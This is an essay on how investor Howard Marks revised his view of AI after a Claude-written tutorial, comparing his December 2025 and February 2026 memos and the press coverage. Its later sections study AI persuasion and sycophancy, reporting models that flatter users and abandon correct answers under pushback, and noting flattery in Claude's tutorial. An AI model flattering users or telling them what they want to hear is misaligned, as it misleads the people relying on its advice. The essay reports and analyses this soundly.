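# Howard Marks's change of view on AI after a Claude tutorial

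## Howard Marks, his memos and the terms they use

Howard Marks is an American investor, the co-founder and co-chairman of Oaktree Capital Management, and the author of memos to the firm's clients. On 9 December 2025 he published a cautious memo about artificial intelligence, *Is It a Bubble?* (the December memo). Eleven weeks later he published *AI Hurtles Ahead* (2026) (the February memo), which draws heavily on a 10,000-word explanation of AI that Anthropic's model Claude had written for him (the tutorial). The business press treated the February memo as a change of mind. In the Fortune article *Legendary investor Howard Marks was skeptical about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) described him as a sceptic whom Claude had left "a bit shaken". Marks returned to the subject in November 2026 with a third memo, *A Layman Thinks About AI* (the November memo).

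### Career and reputation

Marks joined the equity research department of First National City Bank, now Citi, in September 1969, and the bank moved him to its bond department in 1978. Three months later, the head of the department phoned to ask whether he could find out about a man called Milken in California who was dealing in high-yield bonds. These are bonds from companies with weak credit, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Marks credits the rest of his career to being at his desk for that call. He told the story on the podcast My First Million in July 2026, and *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断*, by 龙, provides a transcript in Chinese. In 1995, when Marks was 49, he and his partner Bruce Karsh left their employer and founded Oaktree.

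Oaktree lends money and buys debt. It is best known for distressed debt, the bonds and loans of borrowers who have defaulted or look likely to. A distressed-debt fund buys these far below face value and hopes to recover more than it paid. A lender can never collect more than the promised interest and principal, so much of the work is asking what could go wrong, and Marks brings that outlook to his memos. In *On Bubble Watch*, Marks (2025) calls himself a credit investor who stopped analysing stocks nearly five decades ago and never ventured far into technology.

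Brookfield, a large asset manager, completed its acquisition of Oaktree in July 2026 and now owns all of it (Brookfield Corporation, 2026). *Brookfield Asset Management Raises Record $77B* (Echikson, 2026) puts the price of the last 26% at $3 billion. Brookfield has a commercial interest in the AI boom. The same Brookfield results announcement includes a partnership with Bloom Energy, expanded to $25 billion, for fuel cells that power data centres. Marks is therefore writing from inside the industry that finances AI, though nothing suggests that this shaped what he wrote, and his memos carry a notice that the views are the author's own.

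Marks has written memos since 1990. For almost ten years, no reader replied to any of them. In January 2000 he published "bubble.com", which Oaktree Capital's *The Rewind* credits with making him an "overnight success" after a decade. According to Lichtenberg, Warren Buffett, probably the most famous living investor, has said that when a memo from Marks arrives, he reads it first. The Museum of American Finance keeps the memos in its permanent collection and gave Marks a lifetime achievement award in 2024.

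### The warnings of 2000 and 2005–07

People listen when Marks writes about a boom because of two episodes, the first of which was the dot-com bubble. At the start of 2000, investors were paying very high prices for internet companies with little revenue and usually no profit. In *bubble.com*, Marks (2000) had "absolutely no doubt" that the internet and related technologies were revolutionising life, but he doubted that the companies' shares were worth their price.

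His main historical example was radio. In the 1920s people expected radio to change the world, and it did. RCA was the industry's big winner, and its stock rose from $8 in mid-1927 to $114 in mid-1929. Within three years of the crash it had fallen to $2.50, a loss of about 98%. The Depression explains some of that, as Marks conceded, but 25 years after the peak the stock was still below a third of its old high. An investor in 1929 could have been right about radio and about which company would lead it, and still have lost most of their money.

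He then listed some current prices. Yahoo was worth $119 billion, more than General Motors and Ford together, and its stock sold at just over 1,000 times the year's estimated earnings. Priceline, which auctioned cheap air tickets and had just lost $102 million in a quarter, had a higher market value than United and Continental Airlines combined. Marks wouldn't predict when such stocks would fall. He wrote that saying they were about to decline was like "standing in front of a freight train", and he thought overpriced things could stay overpriced for a long time, or become more so. But the market began to fall within months. In *On Bubble Watch*, 25 years later, Marks credited the memo's success to its having been "right fast".

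The second episode is the run-up to the financial crisis of 2008. In *The Race to the Bottom*, Marks (2007) looked at how lenders compete. A carmaker can win customers by building a better car, but one lender's dollar is the same as another's, so a lender who wants more business has to charge less interest or accept weaker protection against default. In July 2007 Marks published a second warning, "It's All Good", on the excesses of the preceding years and people's readiness to overlook them. In *No Different This Time*, Marks (2007) looked back on that warning in December, when the trouble had begun.

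Oaktree acted on this view. In 2007 and 2008 it raised $11 billion for a distressed-debt fund. The largest such fund before that was Oaktree's own 2002 fund, at about $2.5 billion. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Karsh invested roughly $450 million of it a week for 15 weeks. In 龙's transcript, Marks recalls reasoning that the end of the financial world had no precedent. If it did end, Oaktree's choice would make no difference, but if it didn't and Oaktree hadn't invested, the firm would have failed its clients.

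In the December memo, Marks attributed the success of his two warnings to observation, since he had no expertise in the internet or in sub-prime mortgage securities (bundles of home loans to borrowers with poor credit). "All I did was render observations regarding the behavior taking place around me," he wrote. He thought the calls were valuable mostly for describing the folly, rather than for insisting that it was a bubble. In *The Race Is On*, Marks (2013) was similarly careful about 2007, saying that he had noticed carelessness and found it worrying but had not foreseen a global crisis.

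This account seems honest, but it also limits what the record can prove. Marks chose these two calls himself, as two of his best. In "bubble.com" he admitted that his recent caution about the stock market had been, in a word, "wrong". He also knows that timing made him look better, since he likes to quote an adage that being too far ahead of your time looks the same as being wrong. By watching investors, he can tell when they have stopped caring about price, but not whether a new technology works, how fast it will improve or what jobs it will do. He has to rely on others for that, and in early 2026 he relied on Claude.

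### Price, value and bubbles

Marks belongs to the "value" school of investing, whose followers estimate an asset's intrinsic value and compare it with the price buyers are paying today. Intrinsic value is what the asset is worth based on the earnings it can be expected to produce.

*On Bubble Watch* describes the simplest case, a company that will earn $1 million next year and then shut down. A sensible buyer would pay a little less than $1 million, to make some return. Now suppose the company will earn $1 million every year forever. An analyst discounts later profits because they are worth less than profits now. At a discount rate of 4% a year, next year's million is worth about $962,000 today, and the million due in ten years about $676,000. The discounted profits from all future years add up to $25 million, which is the company's intrinsic value on these assumptions.

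If the company's price is $16 million, that is 16 times its annual earnings, which investors call a price/earnings ratio, or p/e, of 16. That is about the average since the Second World War for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and it would be a bargain here. At $60 million the p/e is 60, which steady profits could never justify, however long they lasted. The buyer needs profits to grow a great deal, or needs somebody else to pay even more. If investors become pessimistic and the p/e drops to 6, the price falls to $6 million and the buyer has lost 90%, even though the company's earnings haven't changed.

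Something similar happened at the start of Marks's career. His bank invested mainly in the "Nifty Fifty", the best and fastest-growing American companies at the time, many of which sold at 60 to 90 times earnings. Many later fell to between 6 and 9 times earnings, and some of the businesses ran into serious trouble. Marks writes that anyone who bought the group on the day he started work and held it for five years lost well over 90%. He concluded that the price you pay is what counts, whatever you buy.

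The example also shows why people can argue about intrinsic value for years. If the discount rate rises from 4% to 8%, the same company is worth $12.5 million, half as much. With a new technology, nobody knows the earnings either.

A bubble is a period in which excessive optimism pushes prices far above intrinsic value. Because intrinsic value is uncertain, Marks looks at investors' psychology. He listens for people who believe there is "no price too high" for some stocks and who are afraid of being left out. New things are especially prone to bubbles because they have no past prices to compare with. A bubble in this sense can form even around a technology that does everything its supporters hope for.

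Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings and machines. In the AI debate it mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. Heavy capex is a bet on future demand, because the company pays before it knows whether earnings will cover the cost.

An active investor chooses particular securities, hoping to beat the market. An index investor buys the whole market, or a fund that tracks an index such as the S&P 500, and pays very low fees because nobody has to choose securities. All investors together own the market, so their average return before costs equals the market's return. Active managers charge more, and most of those who invest in stocks do worse than average, as Marks said in the July interview. Index investors are still exposed to the AI boom. At the end of October 2024, the seven largest companies, including Nvidia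 and Microsoft, made up about a third of the S&P 500.

### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples.

Training builds a model from data. Marks asked Claude how this works for his November memo, and Claude's answer is a fair outline. Developers give the model an enormous amount of text and have it predict the next word. Each time it is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right word more likely. This happens trillions of times. Nobody writes down the rules the model ends up following, and researchers can so far explain only small parts of its inner workings. The outline leaves out the later stages, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

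Inference is running the finished model to serve users. Given five words of a sentence, the model predicts a likely sixth, adds it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Every answer uses computing power, so developers need chips and data centres to run a model as well as to build it. The computing power needed to run it grows with the number of users and how much they ask for.

A prompt is the instructions and material that a user gives the model. It can be one line or many pages with documents attached, and the quality of the answer depends a good deal on it. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at one time.

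An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, normally set by a person, and carries out the steps towards it itself. If someone wants to compare the debts of ten companies, a chatbot that only answers questions can explain how to do it, while an agent can find the accounts, pull out the figures, write and run a program to compare them, recheck a number that looks wrong, and hand over a finished table. Both may use the same language model, but the agent also has tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, and software that lets it keep going until the task is done.

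### Timeline

- 9 December 2025: Marks published the December memo. Bloomberg's *Howard Marks Says AI Terrifying for Jobs, Queries Debt Cost* (2025) covered it the same day.
- 3 February 2026: Many software stocks fell by around 7%, the start of a wider sell-off in the sector.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.
- Early February 2026: Marks's son Andrew, a venture capitalist who works with AI every day, told him that so much had happened that he had to update the December memo.
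- 26 February 2026: Marks published the February memo.
- Mid-July 2026: Marks discussed his view of AI on My First Million. The transcript bears the date 16 July.
- 11 November 2026: Marks published the November memo, which works through eleven questions about investing in AI.

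## What changed in Marks's view between December and February

On 6 February 2026, *Now Top Investors Are Doubting the AI Revolution* (Celarier, 2026) counted Marks among the doubters because of his December memo. By early March, days after the February memo, Lichtenberg and others were presenting him as a convert. This apparent reversal could mean that Marks had formed a new belief about what AI is, raised his estimate of how much it will do, or changed his advice to investors. None of these changes implies the others. He could have learned that AI works differently from how he had imagined without expecting more of it, and he could expect far more of it while still thinking AI shares cost too much.

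Marks changed his mind about what AI is. He also raised his estimate of its potential, which was already high. He repeated his investment advice in the same words.

### The two memos compared

Marks intended the February memo as an "addendum" to December's, so it makes sense to read them as a pair.

| Subject | Marks, December | Marks, February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model works | Not explained | Training teaches a model to reason; he had thought of it as loading in information | Corrected |
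| Whether the technology is real | Potentially "one of the greatest transformational technologies" | "Very real", said "with conviction" | Firmer |
| Whether AI is like earlier inventions | Different in kind, because it may take over cognition | Different in kind, because it can act autonomously | Same claim, new reason |
| What other people think of its potential | Everyone he has met thinks it could be enormous | They probably underestimate it | New |
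| Demand | Growth "totally unpredictable" | Exceeds supply now, but growth could slow | More confident |
| Spending on data centres and chips | Cannot judge whether the companies are right; expects overbuilding | Much of it meets real demand; still expects waste | More favourable |
| Debt | A long warning | Not discussed | Dropped |
| Jobs | Outlook "terrifying" | "I haven't changed my tune" | None |
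| Whether it is a bubble | Nobody can say for certain | Nobody can say for certain | None |
| Advice | Neither all-in nor all-out | The same, quoted from December | None |

### What AI is

In February, Marks admitted that he had been wrong to think of training as "loading the model with information", and of the finished model as something like a search engine that finds data and repeats it. He now explains, based on the tutorial, that a model that absorbs enough text also learns how people structure arguments, how to combine ideas and how to apply patterns of reasoning to unfamiliar situations. He compares the model to a baby, which is born with a brain and develops the ability to reason by taking in the world around it.

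That admission is the only evidence of what he used to believe, because he didn't explain in December how a model works. Lichtenberg applies it to the December memo, writing that Marks then assumed models were little more than glorified search engines. That may well be right, but Marks also wrote in December that AI might take over cognition, "on which humans have thus far had a monopoly", and nobody expects that of a search engine. He most likely took his expectations from the people advising him. He quoted one of them, whom he called his "guide", as saying there was no longer any speculation about whether AI would replace human programmers. So he already believed in December that AI might take over human thinking, and the tutorial gave him an explanation of how it could.

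Developers were training models in broadly the same way in December as in February, so this part of the change wasn't a response to news. Marks had misunderstood something and put it right, so "correction" seems a better word than "reversal", though "reversal" is defensible because his new belief contradicts his old one. The correction was limited. He wrote that there was "no chance" of his understanding how AI does what it does. He still described its process as mainly predicting the next item from past patterns, and he left open whether it could have a new idea.

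Marks also slightly changed how he classed AI among other inventions. In the postscript to the December memo, he viewed it "primarily as an incredible labor-saving device". In February, he used "labor-saving devices" for railroads, computers and the internet, and set AI apart from them because of its autonomy. Claude had encouraged this change in the tutorial by telling him that the December description was right in direction but "conservative in magnitude".

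Claude's criticism was a bit unfair to Marks, though. Earlier in the same December memo, he had written that AI might be less a tool for mankind than "something of a replacement", and that it was likely to differ from earlier developments in kind as well as degree. In February he wrote nearly the same thing, that AI differs from other innovations "not only in magnitude, but in kind", though someone who read the February memo first could easily take this for a new idea.

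### How much AI might do

The strongest-sounding statement in the February memo is that AI is "a very real thing", which Marks says "with conviction". He was answering the question of whether AI is a fad or an illusion, and he hadn't suggested in December that it was. His December memo separated bubbles around purely financial fads, such as sub-prime mortgage securities, from bubbles around real technological progress, such as the railroads and the internet. Fads leave nothing useful behind, whereas technology bubbles can lose investors a fortune and still move the world forward. The historical parallels he discussed at length for AI, including railroads, radio and aviation, were all working technologies.

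Marks held the same opinion in February as in December, but with new conviction. In December he wrote mostly of what AI "may" do or had the "potential" to become. By February he had dropped some of that hedging, though his sentence about conviction still says that AI has the "potential" to alter business and daily life.

Marks's guess that people underestimate AI was new in February. He made it three times in that month's memo and introduced the last one with "if I had to guess", so he wasn't claiming much certainty. It also matters whose opinions he meant, because in December he had reported that he hadn't met anyone who doubted AI's potential to be one of the biggest technological developments of all time. It is hard to see how people who think that could be underestimating it by much.

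His reasons suggest that he was thinking of a wider public. He wrote that many users don't realise how much depends on the prompt, so they never see what a model can do, and that AI seems "amorphous and little understood". His one example involving investors was that they didn't mark down software stocks until 3 February, though Anthropic's coding business had been growing extremely fast for a year or two. But if investors underestimated AI there, they had been paying too much for software companies, which doesn't show whether shares in AI companies were cheap.

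Marks justified raising his estimate after eleven weeks by pointing to the speed of development and to "an incredible leap ahead" in what AI could do, especially in working without supervision. Some of this was new since December, including the models released on 5 February and OpenAI's disclosure that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to debug the model's own training. But he had already known some of it when he wrote the December memo, where he described AI's coding as "world-class" and noted that this hadn't been true a year before.

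Marks also drew on different sources. The December memo is full of people with doubts about the boom, including the investor Paul Kedrosky, who thought lending for AI might already have entered its speculative phase, and the analyst Gil Luria, who criticised loss-making startups that borrow to build data centres for other loss-making startups. For the February memo, Marks relied mainly on Claude, with some help from the AI model Perplexity and long extracts from a blog post by Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI. Even for the case against AI's ability to think, Marks quoted Claude's summary of the sceptics' arguments. These sources could still be right, and a coder who has handed most of the work to AI knows something that a bond analyst doesn't. But Marks was relying more on people and products inside the industry than he had in December, and that alone would probably raise his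 estimate of AI somewhat.

"Update" fits this part of the change. Marks already thought AI might be one of the most important technologies ever, but he became surer of it and began to suspect that most people hadn't caught up.

### What investors should do

Marks ended the February memo by "carrying forward" his advice from December, which he quoted in full. He advised that nobody should go all-in on AI without accepting that they could be ruined, or stay all-out and risk missing a great technological advance. He recommended "a moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence". Just before quoting this advice, he warned that AI investments aren't necessarily cheap "or even fairly priced" just because AI's potential is underestimated. In its own summary of the memo, Oaktree likewise says that Marks is convinced AI is "far from a fad" and that investors must weigh its potential against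 the prices of AI assets.

Marks could have privately changed how much he would recommend investing in AI while keeping the wording identical, because "moderate" has no number attached. A client with 5% of their money in AI and a client with 20% could both say they were following the advice. Marks generally avoids such figures. In an interview with the show TBPN on the day the February memo came out, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Howard Marks on market cycles, contrarian investing* (2026), he dismissed any rule that sets specific numbers for dividing money between stocks and bonds. He said the right level of risk depends on things like a person's age, wealth, dependants and nerve.

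His commentary around the advice did become more favourable to AI. In December he had claimed "absolutely no ability to judge" whether the AI companies' aggressive behaviour was justified. In February he was willing to judge part of it. He noted that more of the money was now going into capacity for inference, which users already wanted, and he thought revenue growth was "validating the capex". But he also warned that demand could slow, or that companies could build faster than demand grows. He repeated his view that the rush to build infrastructure for a new technology always destroys a lot of capital, and saw no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

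The most surprising omission is debt, the subject Marks knows best. He had given it more than two pages in December, writing that lenders can reasonably finance a venture whose outcome is uncertain, but not one whose outcome is "purely a matter of conjecture". The February memo doesn't discuss borrowing at all. This is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it, because an addendum doesn't need to repeat everything, and he returned to AI's effect on the credit markets in the November memo. It is fair to call all these changes a "shift of emphasis", but wrong to call them a "reversal" of his advice.

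### How reports described the change

Much of the apparent reversal comes from how the press had described Marks beforehand. Celarier's article grouped people with quite different objections under a headline about "doubting the AI revolution." Gary Marcus, a scientist and former New York University professor, doubted the technology and argued that language models associate patterns without understanding them. The hedge fund manager Michael Burry took no position on whether AI would change the world, but attacked the way technology companies account for their chips. Celarier quoted Marks's warning about investors' short memories and his questions about circular deals, in which AI companies buy from and invest in one another. Marks's doubts, like Burry's, were about the investment boom.

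In December, Marks already feared that AI would put millions of people out of work, which assumes that the technology works. Bloomberg led with that fear on the day his memo appeared. Anyone who had taken Marks for a sceptic of Marcus's type would naturally read the February memo as a conversion, but Bloomberg's report gave a better idea of his position.

Press descriptions of Marks's view varied a good deal that spring. The Chanticleer column, republished as Hearts and Minds Investments' *Howard Marks is the king of common sense* (2026), called his verdict "chilling". The trade publication Opalesque (2026) treated the February memo only as a follow-up. The news aggregator Forexef carried a summary stating that he had "reversed his stance" but, in the same sentence, that he was still cautious about a bubble. Lichtenberg's headline was about how shaken Marks was, but the article ended with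 both halves of his unchanged advice.

Some reports got the memo's contents wrong. The website Telecomlive claimed in a headline that Marks had dropped the idea of a bubble and was calling AI a substitute instead, although he had explicitly left the bubble question open. The title of gu-log's *The Investor Who Manages $180 Billion Had Claude Write His Memo* (2026) is wrong about who wrote it. Marks quoted Claude at length, but he said he had decided against having it write the memo because he enjoys putting words on paper.

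Marks didn't use the word "revolutionary" in the February memo, though he has been said to have called AI that. The closest match is a mention of the industrial revolution. He wrote that AI had the potential to "vastly alter the business world". He had used "revolutionary" in December, but in a warning that prudence is no match for the dream of getting rich from "a revolutionary technology that 'everyone knows' will change the world". Celarier had quoted that sentence to show that he was a doubter.

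The other phrase, that AI is a "better investor than most people", summarizes several passages in the February memo. Marks wrote that AI can perform "far better than most of us", but he was talking about work in general. A page later he wrote that it has "a lot of the qualities one needs to be a good investor". He then added, on the need to check AI's investment ideas before acting on them, that "most people probably can't make these assessments better than AI can". Together these passages support the paraphrase reasonably well, as long as it keeps the word "most", because Marks also expected some human investors to remain superior to AI. Forexef's version, in which AI "could surpass human capabilities in investment decisions", leaves out that qualification.

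### Andrew Marks and the account Marks gave in July

In the February memo, Marks wrote that "someone" had suggested asking Claude for a tutorial, and that he had gone back to the technology people he consulted in December. On the day the memo was published, he told TBPN that his son Andrew had pushed him to update the December memo and that they had worked out a detailed prompt together. Andrew is co-managing partner of TQ Ventures, which Oaktree Capital describes as a technology-focused venture capital firm with over 80 companies in its portfolio.

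Marks told the story again on My First Million. The episode is dated 15 July on the podcast's page, MFM's *Howard Marks* (2026), and its opening segment has the same title as the February memo. According to an English machine transcript, StationLM's *Howard Marks* (2026), one of the hosts asked him how he had "changed his mind", a phrase Marks didn't repeat. He answered with what Andrew had told him in early February: "Dad, so much has happened. You have to update the memo." This matches what Marks had said five months earlier, so there is little reason to doubt it. He added that he then "rewrote the memo entirely", which is true of most of the text but not of its ending.

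Some of Andrew's companies use AI and others build it, so he was well placed to notice that it had advanced quickly, but he also has a financial interest in it doing well. His father had valued his judgement for years, and much of his father's January 2021 memo, "Something of Value", was about what they discussed while living together during the pandemic.

The host also suggested to Marks that he sounded "a little seduced". Marks replied that it depended on the definition of emotional, and added, "I upgraded my opinion of AI and its potential." He cited Claude's ability to discuss its own strengths and weaknesses, use humour, and put information in terms that were personal to him. These are good reasons to be impressed by a conversation, but fairly weak ones for revising an economic forecast. His next point was a stronger reason, that you can give AI a job without explaining how to do it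 and it will work out a way.

He then said that nothing had ever struck him as so unpredictable, and that he had never felt this way about the internet. He had been making the same point since his March interview in Bloomberg's *Howard Marks on Unpredictability, Importance and Investing in AI* (2026). This helps explain how he could think more highly of AI without changing his advice. If the possible outcomes have become better on average but also more varied, a cautious investor may not want to invest more in AI than before.

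"Upgraded" is a good word for what Marks did to his view of AI, but a Chinese report of the interview overstated the change. The financial site Wallstreetcn ran it under a headline meaning "My view of AI has completely changed", with a summary saying that AI's autonomy and unpredictability had made him let go of his bubble worries altogether. He said nothing of the kind in the English transcript. A month earlier, on the podcast Prof G Markets, he had repeated his December warning that if this much exuberance about a new technology doesn't produce "a money losing bubble, it'll be the first". By 4 November the press was reporting his caution again, and *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) covered his warning to people who see a falling share price as reason enough to buy.

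## How the Claude tutorial was made and why it persuaded him

Marks had asked AI models questions before and got ordinary answers. He credited the tutorial's success "entirely" to "the quality and specificity of the prompts" that his advisers had helped him prepare, so his awe was partly due to the people who wrote them.

### The brief

Marks asked Claude to describe the task it had received. Claude replied that "someone" had designed a nine-module curriculum for him around his December memo and his "intellectual frameworks". The aim was to give him enough technical understanding to write a "credible addendum". Claude had to teach one module at a time, use analogies from his world, demonstrate what AI could do instead of only describing it, and keep to the intellectual honesty his readers expect.

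Marks confirmed that the tutorial had achieved "the goals we'd set for it", but he didn't print the prompts. Claude's summary of them is probably reliable, since a model can read its instructions while it answers, but it leaves out the exact wording, which can matter a great deal. By Marks's account, he asked for a tutorial on AI and the changes of the previous three months. A model given that request will look for changes and tend to present them as important. Andrew had already told his father to update the memo, and the tutorial was meant to help him do it. Nothing in Marks's account suggests that anyone asked Claude to argue that the December memo was still good enough.

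Because the prompts mattered, there is also a limit to what Marks could learn by comparing the tutorial with AI's earlier answers to him. His request was better this time, and perhaps the model was too, but he credited the request. The same prompts might have produced something nearly as good in December. His amazement is therefore better evidence that he had been getting too little out of AI than that AI had improved greatly in eleven weeks.

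### What impressed him

Marks wanted his clients to understand "the level of awe" he felt. He said the tutorial read like "a personal note from a friend or colleague". Claude had used ideas from his old memos, such as the "sea change" in interest rates and the pendulum of investor psychology, as metaphors for AI. It argued logically, made jokes and anticipated objections he might raise. He said it also "bolstered its credibility" by admitting AI's limitations, "just as I might do".

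At least two of these qualities, the analogies and the candour, were in the brief, so Marks was partly admiring what his own side had asked for. The work is still skilful, because plenty of human writers would struggle with the same brief. Readers have some reason to trust a writer more for volunteering a weakness in their own case, but Claude was instructed to be candid, so its candour is less informative.

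The main limitation Claude admitted was that AI might be weak in situations with no precedent, which it described as the situations where Marks's own judgement was "most valuable". It introduced the point by telling him that his "credibility depends on nuance". Marks wrote that he had long believed AI had this limitation and was "glad to have Claude's confirmation". The point may well be correct, but admitting it did not weaken Claude's argument with Marks, who already agreed, and it also complimented him. The other limitations were more routine: AI makes mistakes, sometimes gives a wrong answer without realising it doesn't know, and has a limited context window.

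Marks noticed some of this. He introduced Claude's comparison between his education and its own training with the remark "talk about knowing how to argue a point". He warned that AI's brilliance "may lend it excessive credibility" and quoted the on-screen notice that tells users to double-check Claude's responses. He also challenged one of Claude's main arguments, that companies weren't building too much infrastructure because demand for AI exceeded supply, by pointing out that it ignored the supply still to come. His criticism was strongest on investment, his own subject. He had little knowledge of how AI works to check the tutorial against, which is why he had asked for it.

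### Was it persuasive, or was it right?

In Fortune, Lichtenberg argued that the beauty and persuasiveness of Claude's response might be a reason for scepticism. He wrote that personalisation is one of Claude's core features, and that language models are extremely good at working out a user's background and likely objections from context. In his view, the tutorial seemed to come from a clever friend at work because it "was engineered to feel that way".

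Lichtenberg gave the product slightly too much credit, since Marks's advisers did much of the engineering. But his objection holds either way, because a reader who feels understood can infer that the writer knows something about him, but not that the writer is right about demand for data centres.

The host who told Marks in July that he sounded "a little seduced", identified in 龙's transcript as Shaan Puri, had a similar worry. Puri had been rereading one of Marks's books, which warns that smart people make bad decisions when an idea seduces them. In StationLM's transcript, Marks replied partly by citing Claude's ability "to use what it knows about me". This doesn't really answer Puri, because that ability is what would seduce someone.

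The advisers asked Claude to demonstrate its capabilities, so the tutorial can be judged as a sample of its work. If the tutorial takes a difficult subject, works out what one particular reader knows and cares about, and teaches him in 10,000 words, it is direct evidence that AI can do this, and nobody has to trust what Claude says about itself. The demonstration also has some economic meaning, because investors and employers pay people to do similar work.

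This is a good reply to Lichtenberg, but it covers only part of what Marks took from the tutorial. The tutorial can demonstrate how well Claude explains a subject, but Marks also used it for claims about how autonomous AI had become, how fast demand was growing and how many jobs were at risk, which need evidence from elsewhere. Even as a demonstration, it is limited evidence for a beginner, who can tell whether an explanation is clear but will probably miss a subtle mistake. Marks's choice of subject helped, because there are many published explanations of how language models work. Claude had plenty of good material to learn from, and readers can easily check its account.

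### What experiments say about AI persuasion

Lichtenberg assumed that the tutorial was so persuasive because it was personalised. The best-known experiment on personalised persuasion seemed at first to support him. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far people moved towards their opponent's side.

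When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human without it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

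Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it, but withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalisation raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from slightly below zero to 128%. The experiment therefore shows that a personalised AI can beat human debaters in this format, but not that personalisation was the reason.

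A much larger study found that personalisation mattered little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Nineteen models tried to persuade participants on 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Giving the models personal information, or training them to use it, added 0.43 points to their effect on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

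Information had a larger effect. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have persuaded anyone, since a model told to make facts up became no more convincing. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts starts to include inaccurate ones. Readers who are impressed by how much a model seems to know therefore have more reason to check its claims.

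This result did not hold consistently for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using arguments about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction to use information made no difference overall. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people who took its side by 18.7 points, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error.

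Chen and colleagues also found that people changed their opinions less in conversations where the model hedged or admitted trade-offs. Marks, by contrast, said Claude's admissions made him trust it more. The study's finding is only a correlation, and models may hedge more with people who are already resisting. Marks is also an unusual reader because he associates hedging with good investors. He told My First Million that no sentence beginning "I could be wrong, but" ever got anybody into trouble.

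AI can be more persuasive than even people who are good at persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks to find the most persuasive members of the public. An AI moved opinions on UK policy 5.6 points more than the winners did, and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen people. Marks's response to the tutorial therefore doesn't show that he was unusually easy to persuade, and his long experience judging people's arguments wouldn't necessarily have protected him.

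None of these experiments closely resembles what happened to Marks. The researchers told the models to persuade strangers about politics in a few minutes, whereas Marks's advisers wanted Claude to teach him. Claude could also draw on far more than someone's age and political party, because Marks has published his thinking since 1990. Studies that use richer profiles have had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, messages that ChatGPT tailored to traits such as personality and moral values were effective in marketing, politics and health. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a clumsy reference to Marks's work could have put him off.

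*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests the results may conflict because researchers personalise in such different ways. The effect on Marks was probably larger than half a point, since he was reading about his own life's work. But he was also reading 10,000 words of information on a subject he knew little about, and that alone might have impressed him.

### Did Claude tell him what he wanted to hear?

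Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Models may agree with a user's opinion, praise weak work, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models were sycophantic in 58% of cases on medical and mathematical questions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% after the user disagreed. It also describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased.

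*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that is especially relevant to Marks's praise for the tutorial. In it, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Almost 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Marks praised Claude both for understanding him, by comparing the tutorial to a note from a friend, and for its advice, by saying that it argued logically.

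The extracts that Marks published certainly contain some flattery. Claude told him that his description of AI as a labour-saving device was "the right instinct", and that he had combined other people's ideas into something "genuinely new". But Claude also told him that the same description was too conservative, and corrected his misunderstanding of training. A purely sycophantic model would have done neither. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic assistance could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

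A flattering model can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a model whose language was measurably sycophantic, but people who talked to it made more accurate choices on average on tasks that had a right answer, and they also became more confident. Marks similarly corrected a mistake and came away with more "conviction". The gain in confidence deserves less weight than the correction, because people can feel surer after talking to an AI whether or not they have good reason to.

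If the tutorial was biased towards anyone's opinion, it may have been that of the advisers, who worked with AI, helped write the prompts and set the goal. Marks's December view was the one being revised, so a model that tended to agree with the people who wrote its instructions would have been more likely to challenge him than to agree with him. The published extracts aren't enough to show whether this happened. Marks could easily have tested for it by giving a fresh copy of Claude, or a rival model, the December memo and asking for the best case that nothing important had changed.

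### Claude's maker and its market

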